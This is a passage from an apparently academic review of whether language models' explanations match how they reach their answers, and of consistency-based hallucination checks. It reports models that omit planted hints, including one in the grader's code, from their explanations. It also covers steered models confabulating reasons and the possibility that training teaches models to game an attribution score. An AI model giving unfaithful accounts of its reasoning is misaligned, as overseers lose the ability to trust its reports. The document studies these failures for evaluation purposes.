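| Answer survives a rewording of the reasoning | 47% | 71% | 100% |
| CC-SHAP, explanation after the answer | −0.11 | 0.13 | 0.05 |

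Each percentage is the share of questions on which the model passed. Llama 2 7B fails almost every question on one test but passes more than half on three others. GPT-2, a much weaker model from 2019, hardly ever changed its answer when the researchers tampered with the prompt or the reasoning, so it passed every test that requires the answer to stay the same and failed every test that requires it to change. It scored perfectly on cues only because the cues had no effect.

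Chat models were mostly more self-consistent than their base versions, although the Falcon family was an exception. Parcalabescu and Frank found no trend with model size. Among the earlier tests, the word-insertion test correlated with CC-SHAP most often.

Seven of the models repeated one task three times. Results from the earlier tests varied considerably between runs because the models wrote different explanations, while CC-SHAP scores barely changed. Parcalabescu and Frank count this stability as an advantage and note that the input contributions were almost equal even when the explanations differed. It is also a weakness, because users cannot decide which explanation of an answer to trust if different explanations get nearly the same score. GPT-2 got the highest average CC-SHAP score in the main results, 0.35, on a task where its accuracy was no better than guessing.

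### Ranking the words instead

Admoni, Amir and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to multiple choice on a much larger scale in *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say*. They collected over 85,000 answers from two Llama models, with 3 and 8 billion parameters, on four sets of commonsense and science questions. After each answer, the model wrote five explanations of it.

To save time, they replaced Shapley values with two other attribution methods. LIME hides random sets of words, here 500 times per text, and approximates the resulting probabilities as a sum of the effects of individual words. Layer integrated gradients (LIG) changes a blank input into the real one in small steps and adds up how sensitive the output is to each word at each step.

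They also compared the order of the words as well as their shares. Spearman's rank correlation is

1 − 6 Σ *d*² / [*m*(*m*² − 1)],

where *m* is the number of words and *d* is the difference between a word's two ranks. In the four-word example, the explanation about ten hours only swaps the top two words. The squared differences add up to 2, so the correlation is 1 − 12/60 = 0.8. The explanation about size reverses the order of importance almost completely and scores −0.6.

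On the commonsense questions, the 8-billion-parameter model's scores averaged as follows:

| Measure | Worst of five explanations | Mean | Best of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine, LIME | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| Rank correlation, LIME | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.32 |
| Cosine, LIG | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Rank correlation, LIG | 0.34 | 0.42 | 0.49 |

Admoni and colleagues prefer the rank correlation because it separates the explanations more clearly. In one example, the 3-billion-parameter model chose "windy" for a question about sailing. The highest-scoring explanation was that wind fills sails, while the lowest-scoring one focused on calm seas. But random error also spreads out scores, and the best of five noisy scores will always exceed the worst.

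A comparison of LIME and LIG suggests that this is a serious problem. Admoni and colleagues used both methods to rank the same sets of five explanations for 10,880 questions. The two methods chose the same best explanation about 20% of the time, and their top three overlapped by about 60%. The paper calls this moderate agreement, but two random rankings of five items would produce the same figures on average. Each method may still measure something real, but a user can't rely on the two to agree more often than chance about which explanation matches the answer.

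Attribution methods have known sources of error. Hiding words produces broken text that a user wouldn't write, and the model's response to it may reveal little about how the model answers the whole question. LIME also assumes that the effects of words add up, but "spins" and "fastest" in the example had a much larger effect together than separately.

The scores were about the same for right and wrong answers. Across the four question sets and two models, the rank correlations for the two groups differed by at most 0.011, and neither group was consistently higher. This is expected if wrong answers come from something false the model has learned. A model that has learned that Venus spins fastest will use "shortest day" both to answer and to explain, just as a model that has correctly learned that Jupiter does.

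### Training for agreement

Admoni and colleagues then used direct preference optimization to train the models to write explanations with higher scores. Zhao and Daumé had used the same method to make explanations support their answers more strongly. The two goals differ because an explanation can argue well for an answer and still draw on different words from the ones that produced the answer.

For each question, the training favoured the explanation with the highest rank correlation over the one with the lowest. On the commonsense questions, this raised the larger model's average correlation from 0.18 to 0.21 and left its accuracy at about 70%. Training it only to imitate the best explanations lowered the average to 0.11. Admoni and colleagues conclude that the training must contrast better explanations with worse ones. In a check on a Qwen model, the best and worst scores hardly changed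 and the median fell slightly, from 0.24 to 0.23, so the check only weakly supports their claim that the method works across model families.

The training may have taught the models to rely on the same evidence for the answer and the explanation, or only to produce text that gets good LIME scores. Models trained on one attribution method improved very little when scored with the other. For example, the larger model's LIME score on the commonsense questions was 0.177 before training with LIG and between 0.177 and 0.181 after. Admoni and colleagues argue that the models cannot have been exploiting the quirks of one method, because cosine similarity, which the training never used, also rose, by up to 93% (from about 0.011 to 0.021). But cosine similarity is computed from the same attributions as the score used in training, so errors in those attributions could raise both.

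Training also changes what a high score means. Before training, agreement between the two sets of attributions is some evidence of a common source, because the model wasn't rewarded for that agreement. After training, a model might score well by repeating the influential words in its explanation. Readers would be unlikely to notice, since three graduate students rated explanations from before and after training about equally plausible, at 2.92 and 2.88 out of 3.

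Pres, Li and colleagues (2026) make a general case in *Position* for training models to be consistent across related outputs, including descriptions of their own behaviour. They recommend combining the reward for consistency with an ordinary objective based on correct data, to rule out trivial solutions. For example, a model that answered A to every question and always explained that A was best would be perfectly consistent. Training against an answer key rules out this solution, but no comparable key exists for explanations. Once a model has been trained to raise its consistency score, that score therefore needs checking against a separate test in which the experimenter knows at least one cause of the answer.

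### Guiding the explanation with attributions

Planted hints provide such a test. In *Faithfulness Serum*, Alon, Zimerman and Wolf (2026) used them to evaluate a different method for bringing explanations closer to attributions. They object to measures like CC-SHAP because these have no ground truth. Their method needs no training and intervenes while the model writes.

They first ask which parts of the question contributed to the answer, using layer-wise relevance propagation. This method starts from the model's output and passes its score back through the network, dividing it among the inputs at each layer. Each token *i* of the question receives a relevance *Rᵢ* between 0 and 1. As the model writes its explanation, the researchers increase the attention it pays to the relevant tokens:

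*A*′ᵢ = *Aᵢ* + *αRᵢ*,

where *Aᵢ* is the original attention and *α* sets the strength. They apply this in layers 17 to 19, because the probability of the chosen letter in Llama 3.1 8B begins to rise sharply there. If *α* is too high, the text becomes repetitive, so they use the highest value that leaves it fluent, 0.06 for this model.

The test covered 1,000 MMLU questions for each kind of hint, all of them questions on which the hint had changed the model's answer. The model answered first and explained afterward. These are the percentages of Llama's explanations that acknowledged relying on the hint, as judged by another model:

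| Hint | Plain request | Plain request, guided | Request to name hints | Request to name hints, guided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer obtained without permission | 8.6 | 15.9 | 48.3 | 62.3 |
| Answer in tags around the question | 3.0 | 10.0 | 7.2 | 13.4 |
| A Stanford professor's opinion | 36.1 | 47.7 | 59.4 | 65.6 |
| Answer in the grader's code | 2.8 | 10.7 | 24.5 | 25.8 |

Guidance helped in every row, but most explanations still omitted the hint. For three of the four hints, a more direct request helped more than guidance did. Adjusting *α* separately for each explanation raised the first column of guided results further, to 34.0% for the grader's code, but required writing about seven explanations per question.

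The test used only questions on which the hint had influenced the answer. Anything that made the model mention hints more often would therefore raise the score, including a tendency to report influence whether or not there was any. Mehta's experiment found many false reports of influence when prompts asked models to look for hints. Attributions should help, because a hint that the model ignored should receive little relevance, but testing this would require questions on which the hint was present and had no effect. Alon and colleagues report smaller gains when they replaced the relevance scores with simpler ones based on attention, which suggests that the attributions contribute something.

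They also varied the person giving the hint. Without guidance, Llama credited a Stanford professor in 21.2% of explanations, a neurosurgeon in 20.1%, a street vendor in 10.7% and a taxi driver in 2.3%. These explanations all came from cases where the hint had changed the answer, so the model was least likely to acknowledge the sources a reader would most want to question. Guidance raised the taxi driver's figure to 13.0% and the professor's to 43.8%. The professor's 21.2% is well below the 36.1% found in the main experiment with what appears to be the same hint, so comparisons within one experiment are more reliable than the absolute percentages.

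### Reading the answer before the reasoning

Cox and colleagues looked at the model's internal state, rather than at input attributions, to find out whether the answer was already set before the model wrote any reasoning. They tested five instruction-tuned models from the Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 families, with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, on four tasks with two options each. The tasks were to detect anachronisms and to judge whether a conclusion followed from some premises, whether an action was socially acceptable, and whether a sentence about sport was plausible.

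At each layer, a model represents the text so far as a long list of numbers, its activations. The researchers recorded these at the colon in "Let's think step by step:", the last token before the reasoning. They used 500 training examples per task to average the activations that preceded a final "yes" and, separately, those that preceded a final "no". The difference between the two averages is a direction that serves as a simple classifier, called a linear probe.

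Suppose each activation had only two numbers, and the activations averaged (3, 1) before "yes" and (1, 3) before "no". The probe direction is the difference between these averages, (2, −2). A new activation of (4, 1) has a cosine similarity of 0.51 with this direction, which indicates "yes", while (1, 2) has a similarity of −0.32, which indicates "no". The experiment randomized which letter stood for which answer, so the probe could not succeed by detecting a preference for A.

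The AUROC below measures how well the probe separates "yes" answers from "no" answers, whether or not they were correct. The ranges cover the five models.

| Task | AUROC of the probe | Answers changed with reasoning removed | Answers changed with misleading reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anachronisms | 0.99–1.00 | 2–14% | 52–78% |
| Social acceptability | 0.99–1.00 | 0–2% | 10–38% |
| Sport | 0.81–0.96 | 10–52% | 16–54% |
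| Logical deduction | 0.69–0.88 | 0–20% | 18–40% |

On most tasks, the final answer was largely predictable before the model wrote any reasoning. Logical deduction was the exception, and reasoning also made a large difference there, raising Gemma 2 9B's accuracy from 65% to 90%. The models seem to have worked out more of the answer as they wrote on this task.

Cox and colleagues replace the reasoning with dots and treat this as the direct test of whether the model formed its answer beforehand. The logic results count against this interpretation. Qwen 2.5 3B kept its answer every time the reasoning was replaced, yet the probe's AUROC was only 0.69. Either the model had already formed an answer in a way that a linear probe cannot detect, or it computed the answer only at the end of the prompt. In the second case, the model did not need the reasoning, but it had not formed its answer beforehand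 either.

An explanation can also be faithful even if the model reached its answer before writing it. Cox and colleagues examined which words lay closest to the probe directions and found general concepts, such as "impossible" for anachronisms, more often than answer labels. If a model's early answer is based on the fact that nobody had an iPhone at Iwo Jima, and its explanation then states that fact, the explanation correctly describes what produced the answer, although the written reasoning did not produce it.

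### Steering towards the wrong answer

A probe can predict a model's answer from something that doesn't influence that answer. To test for influence, Cox and colleagues added a multiple of the probe direction to the model's activations at every token it wrote. They started from questions that the model had answered correctly and pushed the activations towards the other answer. As a control, they pushed equally hard in random directions at right angles to the probe direction.

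Pushing along the probe direction changed more answers than pushing in a random direction, especially in the larger models, where random pushes had less effect. Random pushes still changed many answers. The rate tended to level off at about half, as it would if a model were guessing between two options. Very strong pushes in either direction produced text from which the researchers could not extract an answer.

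In one example, a model had correctly judged a sentence about the footballer Lionel Messi implausible. Under steering, it wrote that Messi is a basketball player and judged the sentence plausible. GPT-5-mini sorted such replies by whether all the premises were true and whether the conclusion followed. In a random sample of 200, its verdicts were:

| | Conclusion follows | Conclusion does not follow |
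|---|---|---|
| All premises true | Sound reasoning: 5 | Non-entailment: 40 |
| At least one premise false | Confabulation: 47 | "Hallucination" in the paper's narrow sense: 108 |

All 200 answers were wrong, so the judge must have erred in the five cases it labeled sound. When the judge classified the same replies again, 81.5% of the labels stayed the same.

A check on answer-explanation consistency tests only whether the explanation supports the answer, which is the difference between the two columns. A perfect check would flag the 148 replies on the right and pass the 52 on the left. It would flag a reply that says limes are the cheapest fruit and then rejects the statement that limes are the cheapest. It would pass the basketball player example, because the conclusion follows from the false premise. Catching confabulation requires checking whether the premises are true. A perfect fact-checker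 would flag 155 of the 200 replies but miss the 40 cases of non-entailment.

These proportions are weak evidence about ordinary mistakes. The largest group consists of replies with a false premise and a conclusion that doesn't follow, and its share grew as steering became stronger. Ordinary wrong answers probably include fewer of these replies, so a consistency check would catch fewer errors. Non-entailment may also be partly an artefact, because steering continued up to the final letter and could have flipped the answer after the model had reasoned correctly. Cox and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest stopping the steering before the answer to separate the two effects.

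### A signal at each option

With more than two options, a model might assess each one as it reads it. *Inducing post-hoc chain-of-thought reasoning in LLMs on multiple-choice question answering tasks* reports a signal of this kind of assessment in models from three families. A direction in the activations at the last few tokens of an option, and at the separator after it, represents the model's estimate of how correct that option is. Steering along this direction made the models confabulate reasoning for the option the experimenters had chosen. In the planet question, for example, raising the signal after "Venus" would make the model argue that Venus spins fastest. The study found less post-hoc reasoning on questions that need step-by-step mathematics, which fits the weaker probe results on logical deduction.

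This cannot be the only way models choose. *correct answer features cannot explain multiple choice*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that a model reading the first option has not yet seen the others. If a question asks which of Earth and Mars has the shorter day, the model can't tell at the word "Earth" whether that is the right answer. The problem is worse when the question comes after the options. In that format, the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.1 70B still answered 92% of a set of easy science questions correctly, compared with 99% in the usual order. Nearly the same attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, contributed most to the answer in both formats. The post covers only Llama 3 models, and its author accepts that a signal at each option may still assist some other mechanism.

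### When the early answer gives way

In Cox and colleagues' experiment, models abandoned their early answers most readily on anachronisms, a task with some of the best probe results. The probes' AUROC on this task was at least 0.99 in every model, but when the researchers replaced a model's correct reasoning with a slightly altered version that implied the opposite, between 52% and 78% of the answers changed. Cox and colleagues describe the early answer as "held defeasibly", meaning that later reasoning can overturn it. A probe reading taken before the reasoning therefore cannot show that the reasoning had no power to change the answer. The answer may have stayed the same because the model's own reasoning agreed with it.

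The probe was much worse at predicting the answers of GPT-OSS 20B, a model trained to reason at length, except on anachronisms, where the AUROC was above 0.9. Even on anachronisms, steering changed hardly more answers than random pushes did. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) draws a similar distinction, for medical multiple-choice questions, between detecting a failure in a model's activations and correcting it by steering. Cox and colleagues suspect that reasoning models settle more of the answer while they write, but one model and one steering method are not enough to establish that.

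## How consistency is turned into a hallucination score

Probes and steering need access to a model's activations, which users of commercial systems don't have. But users can compare several outputs and use the comparison to score how likely an answer is to be wrong. The simplest score is repeat agreement. If a model answers the planet question ten times and picks B seven times, its agreement on B is 0.7. But a model that has learned something false can give the same wrong answer every time, so researchers have hoped that explanations would reveal errors that comparing letters misses.

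Most of the scores below measure confidence, so a low value suggests hallucination. Subtracting such a score from 1 gives a suspicion score with the same AUROC. Unlike in the earlier experiments, the aim here is to separate right answers from wrong ones, so a score can succeed even if the explanations it uses are unfaithful.

### Flaws in a single explanation

In *The Unreliability of Explanations in Few-shot Prompting for Textual Reasoning*, Ye and Durrett (2022) used flaws in a model's explanations to calibrate its answers, which means adjusting the confidence in each answer to match how often such answers are right.

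An explanation may contain a false statement or fail to support the chosen option. Suppose a model is right 80% of the time when its explanation has neither flaw and 40% of the time when it has either. A calibrator could learn these rates from questions with known answers and assign a confidence of 0.8 or 0.4 to each new answer.

This takes one call for the answer and explanation, plus the work of checking the explanation. The check is the hard part because it requires knowing whether the explanation's statements are true. The later methods mostly compare a model's outputs with one another instead of using outside knowledge.

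### Asking in both orders

In 2024, several leading models answered that 9.11 is greater than 9.9. Xie (2024), in *Order Matters in Hallucination*, noticed that the wrong replies had the answer in the first sentence and the justification after it. Claude got the comparison right when asked plainly, but wrong when told to answer before reasoning.

Xie's check calls the model twice, asking for the answer first in one call and the reasoning first in the other. If the chosen options differ, at least one is wrong. The check is meant to catch answers that a model commits to too early and then justifies.

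The score doesn't show whether the answer given before the reasoning or the one given after it is wrong. Asked whether Nigeria has won a Nobel Prize, Claude 3.5 Sonnet said no when it answered first, and explained that Wole Soyinka had received his prize as an individual. When it reasoned first, it started from Soyinka's 1986 prize and answered yes, which the answer key marks as correct. On another question, about when to watch out for vampires, the model correctly said that vampires aren't real when it answered first, but said "at night" when it reasoned first, using vampire folklore.

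Xie tested four models from 2024 on four sets of multiple-choice questions. The two orders led to the same answer in 66% to 90% of cases, depending on the model and the questions. Xie reports no detection rate for wrong answers, but the published figures allow an estimate. On 1,000 LogiQA questions, Claude gave the same answer in both orders 870 times. It was right on 72.5% of the questions when it answered first, and on about 38% of those where the two orders disagreed. For the answer-first replies, this gives roughly:

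| | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Both orders gave the same answer | 676 | 194 |
| The orders gave different answers | 49 | 81 |

Treating disagreement as a sign of error would therefore catch 81 of the 275 wrong answers (29%) and falsely flag 7% of the right ones, which corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.61. The check misses most errors because the model makes the same mistake in both orders.

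Xie also proposes the agreement rate as a measure of a model's reliability, because more consistent models were usually more accurate. On TruthfulQA, the correlation between consistency and answer-first accuracy was 0.999, but across only four models. Accuracy also produces agreement automatically, because two correct answers to the same question match. The same effect occurs in Bentham and colleagues' comparisons of answers with and without reasoning.

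In a third call, the model can review both replies and choose a final answer. On questions where the two orders gave different answers, the final answers were more accurate than those from the better order in 11 of the 16 combinations of model and question set, equally accurate in three and less accurate in two. When both replies contained the same mistake, the model nearly always accepted it.

### Justifying several candidates

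Repeat agreement and the order check examine only answers the model has already given. In *Think Twice Before Trusting*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2024) suspect that this leads to overconfidence, because models tend to favour their own answers. They suggest examining the rival answers as well.

They first tested the idea on pairs of questions that differ by a small edit and have different right answers. One could pair the planet question with a version that asks for the longest day, to which the answer is Venus. A model that answers Jupiter to both must be wrong at least once. With *c* for the model's confidence in its original answer, *c*′ for its confidence in its answer to the edited question, and *k* for the number of options, the adjusted confidence is

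- ½(*c* + *c*′) if the two answers differ
- ½[*c* + (1 − *c*′)/(*k* − 1)] if they are the same.

Suppose the model answers Jupiter to the original question with a confidence of 0.9. If it answers Venus to the edited question with 0.8, its adjusted confidence in Jupiter is 0.85. If it answers Jupiter again with 0.8, the adjusted confidence is about 0.48. In tests with GPT-3.5 on film reviews and pairs of sentences, this adjustment improved the AUROC by lowering confidence in wrong answers. However, people had written the edited versions, and few datasets come with them.

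The full method therefore uses forced justifications, like those in the experiments that fix the answer. The model first justifies each option in a separate call. It then receives the question with all the justifications and gives a probability for each answer. These probabilities depended on the order of the justifications, so Li and colleagues shuffled them and averaged the results. A question with four options takes four calls for the justifications and one more for each order used.

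The method should help when a model has learned a relevant fact but didn't use it in its answer. A model that answered Venus with little reasoning may produce the fact that Jupiter's day lasts ten hours when it has to argue for Jupiter, and lower its confidence in Venus when given both arguments. The method can't correct a falsehood that the model has firmly learned.

Becker and Soatto (2024), in *Cycles of Thought*, rebuilt the method from its published description, without access to the original code. They tested it as a rival to their own method, using GPT-3.5 Turbo on five multiple-choice datasets. The rebuilt method's AUROC averaged 0.67, compared with 0.62 when the model gave probabilities for its five best guesses without seeing justifications. The justifications didn't help on medical questions. On the one dataset both studies used, their results were slightly below those Li and colleagues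 had reported.

### Stable explanations

People are confident in an answer when they can explain it well and can't find a reasonable explanation for any other. Becker and Soatto base their own method on this idea. It samples several explanations and checks which options they support, in three steps:

1. The model explains and then answers. The experimenter keeps the explanation, *e*, and discards the answer.
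2. The model receives the question as a premise and the explanation as a hypothesis, and judges whether the hypothesis is correct. The probability it gives to "true" becomes the weight of the explanation, *ρ*.
3. The model receives the question again, with the explanation as an argument, and the experimenter records the probability of each option.

With *N* explanations, the confidence in option *y* is the weighted average

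Σ *ρₙ* P(*y* | *x*, *eₙ*) / Σ *ρₙ*,

where *x* is the question and both sums run from 1 to *N*. Becker and Soatto used five explanations, which takes 15 calls in addition to the one that produced the answer under examination. Ten of these return only a single token, but the user needs access to token probabilities, which some commercial services don't provide.

With three explanations for the planet question, the calculation might look like this:

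| Explanation | Weight | Probability of B |
|---|---|---|
| "Jupiter turns once in about ten hours." | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| "Earth and Mars turn once in about a day." | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| "The answer is always B." | 0.1 | 0.9 |

The weighted sum is 0.72 + 0.18 + 0.09 = 0.99, and the weights add up to 1.6, so the confidence in B is 0.62. An unweighted average would be 0.67. The third explanation strongly favours B but would be useless for any other question, and its low weight keeps it from raising the score much. Becker and Soatto use a similar example to justify the weights.

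The method should give a low score when explanations lead to different options, or when the explanations for the chosen option are poor. But it would give a high score to a wrong answer if the explanations share a false claim that the model treats as true. For example, if every explanation includes the claim that Venus spins fastest, and the model treats it as true, all of them will get high weights and lead to D.

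The weight probably measures whether the model judges the explanation correct, although Becker and Soatto describe it as a test of whether the question entails the explanation. The planet question doesn't entail that Jupiter turns in ten hours, so a model has to use information from its training to judge that statement correct.

They also tried using the probability of the explanation's wording as a sign of its quality. They had GPT-3.5 Turbo justify right and wrong answers to TruthfulQA questions, and the two sets of justifications were about equally probable. The weight separated them better, because many justifications for wrong answers scored low. The separation largely disappeared when they changed the prompt to ask whether the explanation was the most likely one, or whether it completely described the question. The method may therefore depend heavily on the wording of the second step.

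### Results on five multiple-choice datasets

The five datasets cover common sense, common misconceptions, medicine, law and physics. These are the average AUROC values:

| Method | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4 Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| Model states its confidence | 0.610 | 0.671 |
| Model gives probabilities for its five best guesses | 0.619 | 0.731 |
| Probabilities of the option letters | 0.742 | 0.797 |
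| Repeat agreement, with reasoning before each answer | 0.789 | 0.801 |
| Stable explanations | 0.800 | 0.859 |
| Stable explanations, step-by-step prompt | 0.802 | 0.852 |

Stable explanations did better than repeat agreement by 0.058 on GPT-4 Turbo and by at most 0.013 on GPT-3.5 Turbo. Both model versions date from late 2023, so the size of these gains is a poor guide to how the method would perform on current models.

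With GPT-3.5 Turbo, the method did not help on the two datasets with short questions. On common sense, its AUROC was 0.779 at best, compared with 0.793 for letter probabilities. On physics, it was 0.834, compared with 0.847 for repeat agreement. Becker and Soatto suggest that extra explanations help less with simple questions, such as the planet question.

The reported improvement in GPT-4 Turbo's results on every dataset holds only if one chooses the better of the two prompts for each dataset. The simple prompt scored slightly below the best alternative on medicine and physics, and the step-by-step prompt scored well below it on law. The samples were also small, with 100 questions per dataset. GPT-4 Turbo got 92% of the physics questions right, so its AUROC on that subject depended on only about eight wrong answers.

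A method can rank answers well and still give inaccurate confidence values. If it assigns 0.9 to 20 answers and only 14 are right, its confidence is 0.2 too high for that group. The expected calibration error averages such gaps over groups of answers with similar confidence. On GPT-4 Turbo, this error was between 0.137 and 0.144 for all the methods in the table. On GPT-3.5 Turbo, stable explanations had larger errors (0.189 with the simple prompt and 0.176 with the other) than repeat agreement (0.150). The reconstruction of Li and colleagues' method had an even smaller error, about 0.13, even though its AUROC was much lower.

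Becker and Soatto object to this measure because it assumes that new questions resemble the test questions. That is a fair warning about applying calibration results to different questions. But a user who takes a score of 0.9 to mean that nine in ten answers are right would still be misled if only seven in ten were.

### Which part of the method helps

Becker and Soatto also tested the two main parts of their method separately on GPT-3.5 Turbo. With the option probabilities and equal weights for all explanations, the AUROC averaged 0.805. With the explanation weights applied only to the letters the model chose after each explanation, it averaged 0.767. The full method reached 0.811.

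Almost all of the benefit therefore came from recording how strongly each explanation favoured each option. The weights added only 0.006, and this gain is uncertain because, for the law questions, the table of these results appears to use the full method's score with the step-by-step prompt, which was 0.792. With the simple prompt, the full method scored 0.736, below the 0.774 for equal weights.

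The position of the explanation mattered more. When the model wrote its explanations after an answer, the average AUROC fell from 0.800 to 0.766, and the calibration error rose from 0.189 to 0.249. This is to be expected, because when the model reads back an argument for the letter it already chose, that letter's probability will rise whether or not it is right.

The gain may also come from reasoning itself. The models gave the scored answers directly, without reasoning, but writing explanations gave them a chance to think again. On physics questions, GPT-3.5 Turbo was right 57% of the time when it answered directly and 72% of the time when it chose the option with the highest stable-explanation score. So some wrong answers were easy to detect because the model no longer agreed with them after reasoning. A model that already reasons at length before answering would probably benefit less.

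The sampled explanations don't have to include the one the user received. Five new explanations that support B would raise the confidence in the answer, but they wouldn't show that the explanation the user saw was faithful.

### Comparing whole lines of reasoning

The stable explanations method measures which answer each explanation leads to. RACE, introduced by Wang, Su and colleagues (2025) in *Joint Evaluation of Answer and Reasoning Consistency for Hallucination Detection*, also compares the explanations with one another. It is designed for reasoning models, whose long reasoning can vary even when the answer doesn't. In one of the paper's examples, three of four sampled answers mention New York City, but the model reached them through different reasoning and invented some of the facts.

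They start from a formula in information theory. Entropy, *H*, measures how unpredictable something is. It is 0 bits when there is only one possible outcome and 1 bit when there are two equally likely ones. For the reasoning *R* and the answer *A* to a question *Q*,

*H*(*R*, *A* | *Q*) = *H*(*R* | *Q*) + *H*(*A* | *Q*) − *I*(*R*; *A* | *Q*).

The last term is the mutual information, which is how much one learns about the answer from knowing the reasoning. Suppose a model follows one of two lines of reasoning on the planet question, each half the time. There are three simple cases, with all values in bits:

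| How the reasoning leads to answers | *H*(*R*) | *H*(*A*) | *I*(*R*; *A*) | *H*(*R*, *A*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both lines always lead to Jupiter | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| One always leads to Jupiter, the other to Venus | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Each leads to Jupiter or Venus equally often | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

The total is the same in the first two cases, although the model always gives the same answer in one and splits evenly between two answers in the other. The total would therefore be a poor suspicion score. RACE does not calculate it, and uses the formula only as a guide to what to measure.

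The method generates one main output and five further samples. A separate model with 8 billion parameters condenses each stretch of reasoning into its key steps. RACE then adds four scores, each of which should be higher for more suspect answers:

- **Reasoning consistency.** A classifier estimates how likely each sampled line of reasoning is to contradict each step of the main one. Steps that receive more attention when the condensing model processes the main answer count for more.
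- **Answer uncertainty.** The method groups sampled answers with similar meanings and calculates the entropy of the groups, with an adjustment for how similar the answers in each group are.
- **Reasoning-answer alignment.** The condensing model reads the main reasoning, and the score measures how uncertain it is when predicting the sampled answers.
- **Internal coherence.** This is the share of names and other entities in the full main reasoning that are missing from the condensed version. A high share is meant to indicate speculation that led nowhere.

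All four scores count equally. The third comes closest to measuring answer-explanation consistency, although it compares the main reasoning with the answers from the other samples.

The method requires six long outputs, six condensed versions and some short calculations. In a test on 100 questions with one 8-billion-parameter reasoning model, it raised the average time per question from 31 to 46 seconds. Most of the increase came from generating the five extra outputs, which was done in parallel with the main one.

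### Which RACE scores detect errors

Wang and colleagues tested RACE on six open reasoning models and four sets of questions. Two sets contain general and trivia questions, the third requires combining several facts, and the fourth contains questions about a supplied passage. The AUROC values ranged from 0.72 to 0.91. RACE outperformed every alternative in 23 of the 24 combinations of model and question set, usually by 0.02 to 0.05. The exception was QwQ-32B on the passage questions, where RACE scored 0.774 and an older method that measures the entropy of answer meanings scored 0.803.

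They also tested each part of RACE on the questions that require combining facts. These are averages over five of the models:

| Score | AUROC when used alone | AUROC of the other three without it |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning consistency | 0.773 | 0.764 |
| Answer uncertainty | 0.756 | 0.780 |
| Reasoning-answer alignment | 0.685 | 0.785 |
| Internal coherence | 0.555 | 0.787 |

All four together reached an AUROC of 0.790. Comparing separate attempts at the reasoning was the most useful part, and by itself came within 0.02 of the full method. Removing the alignment score reduced the AUROC by only 0.005, which suggests that the match between reasoning and answer adds little once the attempts have been compared. A model that makes up its reasons will often make up different ones next time, but each explanation can still fit its own answer well.

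The condensing step also mattered. When Wang and colleagues compared the full reasoning directly, the AUROC on the same questions was between 0.54 and 0.66. Long reasoning contains false starts and abandoned guesses, which can contradict another attempt even if both end with the same argument.

The tests don't show whether RACE achieves one of its main aims, finding false reasoning behind answers that look correct. Another model labelled each final answer right or wrong by comparing it with the answer key, and nobody labelled the reasoning. If a model correctly answered "New York City" after inventing several facts, a high RACE score would count as a false alarm.

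### What changes with fixed options

The RACE experiments used open questions, where a model has to supply a name, date or phrase itself. When a model chooses from only four letters, its blind guesses match each other far more often, so answer uncertainty should be less useful for multiple choice. It is easier to calculate, though, because letters don't have to be grouped by meaning.

Comparing the reasoning could then become more important. A model that is guessing may pick B twice for different reasons, writing first that Jupiter turns in ten hours and then that small planets turn fastest. Different reasons aren't always a bad sign, though. "Jupiter turns in ten hours" and "Earth and Mars take about a day and Venus takes months" are different arguments for B, and both are true. RACE looks for contradictions between steps, so it shouldn't penalise this difference if the classifier works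 well.

RACE's internal coherence score could count the elimination of wrong options as speculation. A careful model might rule out Earth, Mars and Venus before choosing Jupiter. If the condensed version of its reasoning mentions only Jupiter, three of the four planets are missing and the score is 0.75.

The alignment score would be simpler, since the experimenter could give the model its main reasoning and record the probabilities of the four answer letters, as in the third step of stable explanations. The weight of evidence, which Zhao and Daumé used to measure consistency, would also subtract the support the answer had before the model received the reasoning.

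### Clustering the reasons for each option

Petullo, George and colleagues (2026), in *VecCISC*, compare explanations on multiple-choice questions, but they do so to choose an answer with less computation. They build on a method in which a model answers a question many times, a critic model rates each answer and its reasoning from 0 to 1, and the option with the highest total rating wins. Generating 20 answers takes 20 model calls, and rating them takes another 20.

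VecCISC reduces the number of ratings. It first groups the samples by chosen option. An embedding model then converts each explanation into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists, and an algorithm sorts the explanations for each option into clusters. The critic rates only the explanation nearest the centre of each cluster. This should save money by not rating near-duplicates and reduce the influence of defective text. In one example, a model's explanation of how scientists should report research on dinosaurs broke down into gibberish, but it was in a cluster with two normal explanations, and the method selected one of those for the critic.

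Petullo and colleagues tested five models on five datasets, including CommonsenseQA, GPQA and a harder version of MMLU. Accuracy was about the same as when the critic rated every explanation, and usually slightly higher than with a majority vote. On the harder MMLU questions, GPT-4o mini averaged 66.1%, compared with 65.9% when the critic rated everything and 64.6% with the vote.

The clustering algorithm that saved more reduced the number of critic calls by about 35% and the critic's token use by 36%. The paper also reports a 47% reduction in total token use, but this doesn't fit its other figures. If the critic accounts for 77% of all tokens, as the paper states, a 36% reduction in the critic's tokens lowers the total by only about 28%.

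The study does not measure how well the method detects wrong answers. One could use the winning option's share of the total support as a confidence score. For example, if the selected explanations for B contribute 0.9 and 0.8 and the only one for D contributes 0.3, B has 1.7 out of 2.0, or 85%. This score would still depend on the critic, because a critic that makes the same mistake about Venus would rate the explanations for D highly.

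The number of clusters would be a poor measure of uncertainty. In another example, GPT-4o mini answered 20 times that the 1996 film *Kingpin* is about bowling. Every explanation gave essentially the same reason, that the plot centres on the sport, but the method had to divide them into nine clusters. One contained five short plot summaries, and another five explanations that went through the ten options one by one. The clusters partly reflected how the model presented its reason, which is little evidence of whether the reason itself changed.

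## How well the checks find wrong answers

A hallucination score can be used as a check by setting a cut-off and distrusting every answer that scores above it. In a hypothetical example, a model gives 1,000 answers, 200 of them wrong, and a check flags 30% of the wrong answers and 5% of the right ones. The check flags 100 answers, of which 60 are wrong, and misses 140 errors. A user who discards the flagged answers keeps 900, of which 15.6% are wrong, down from 20%.

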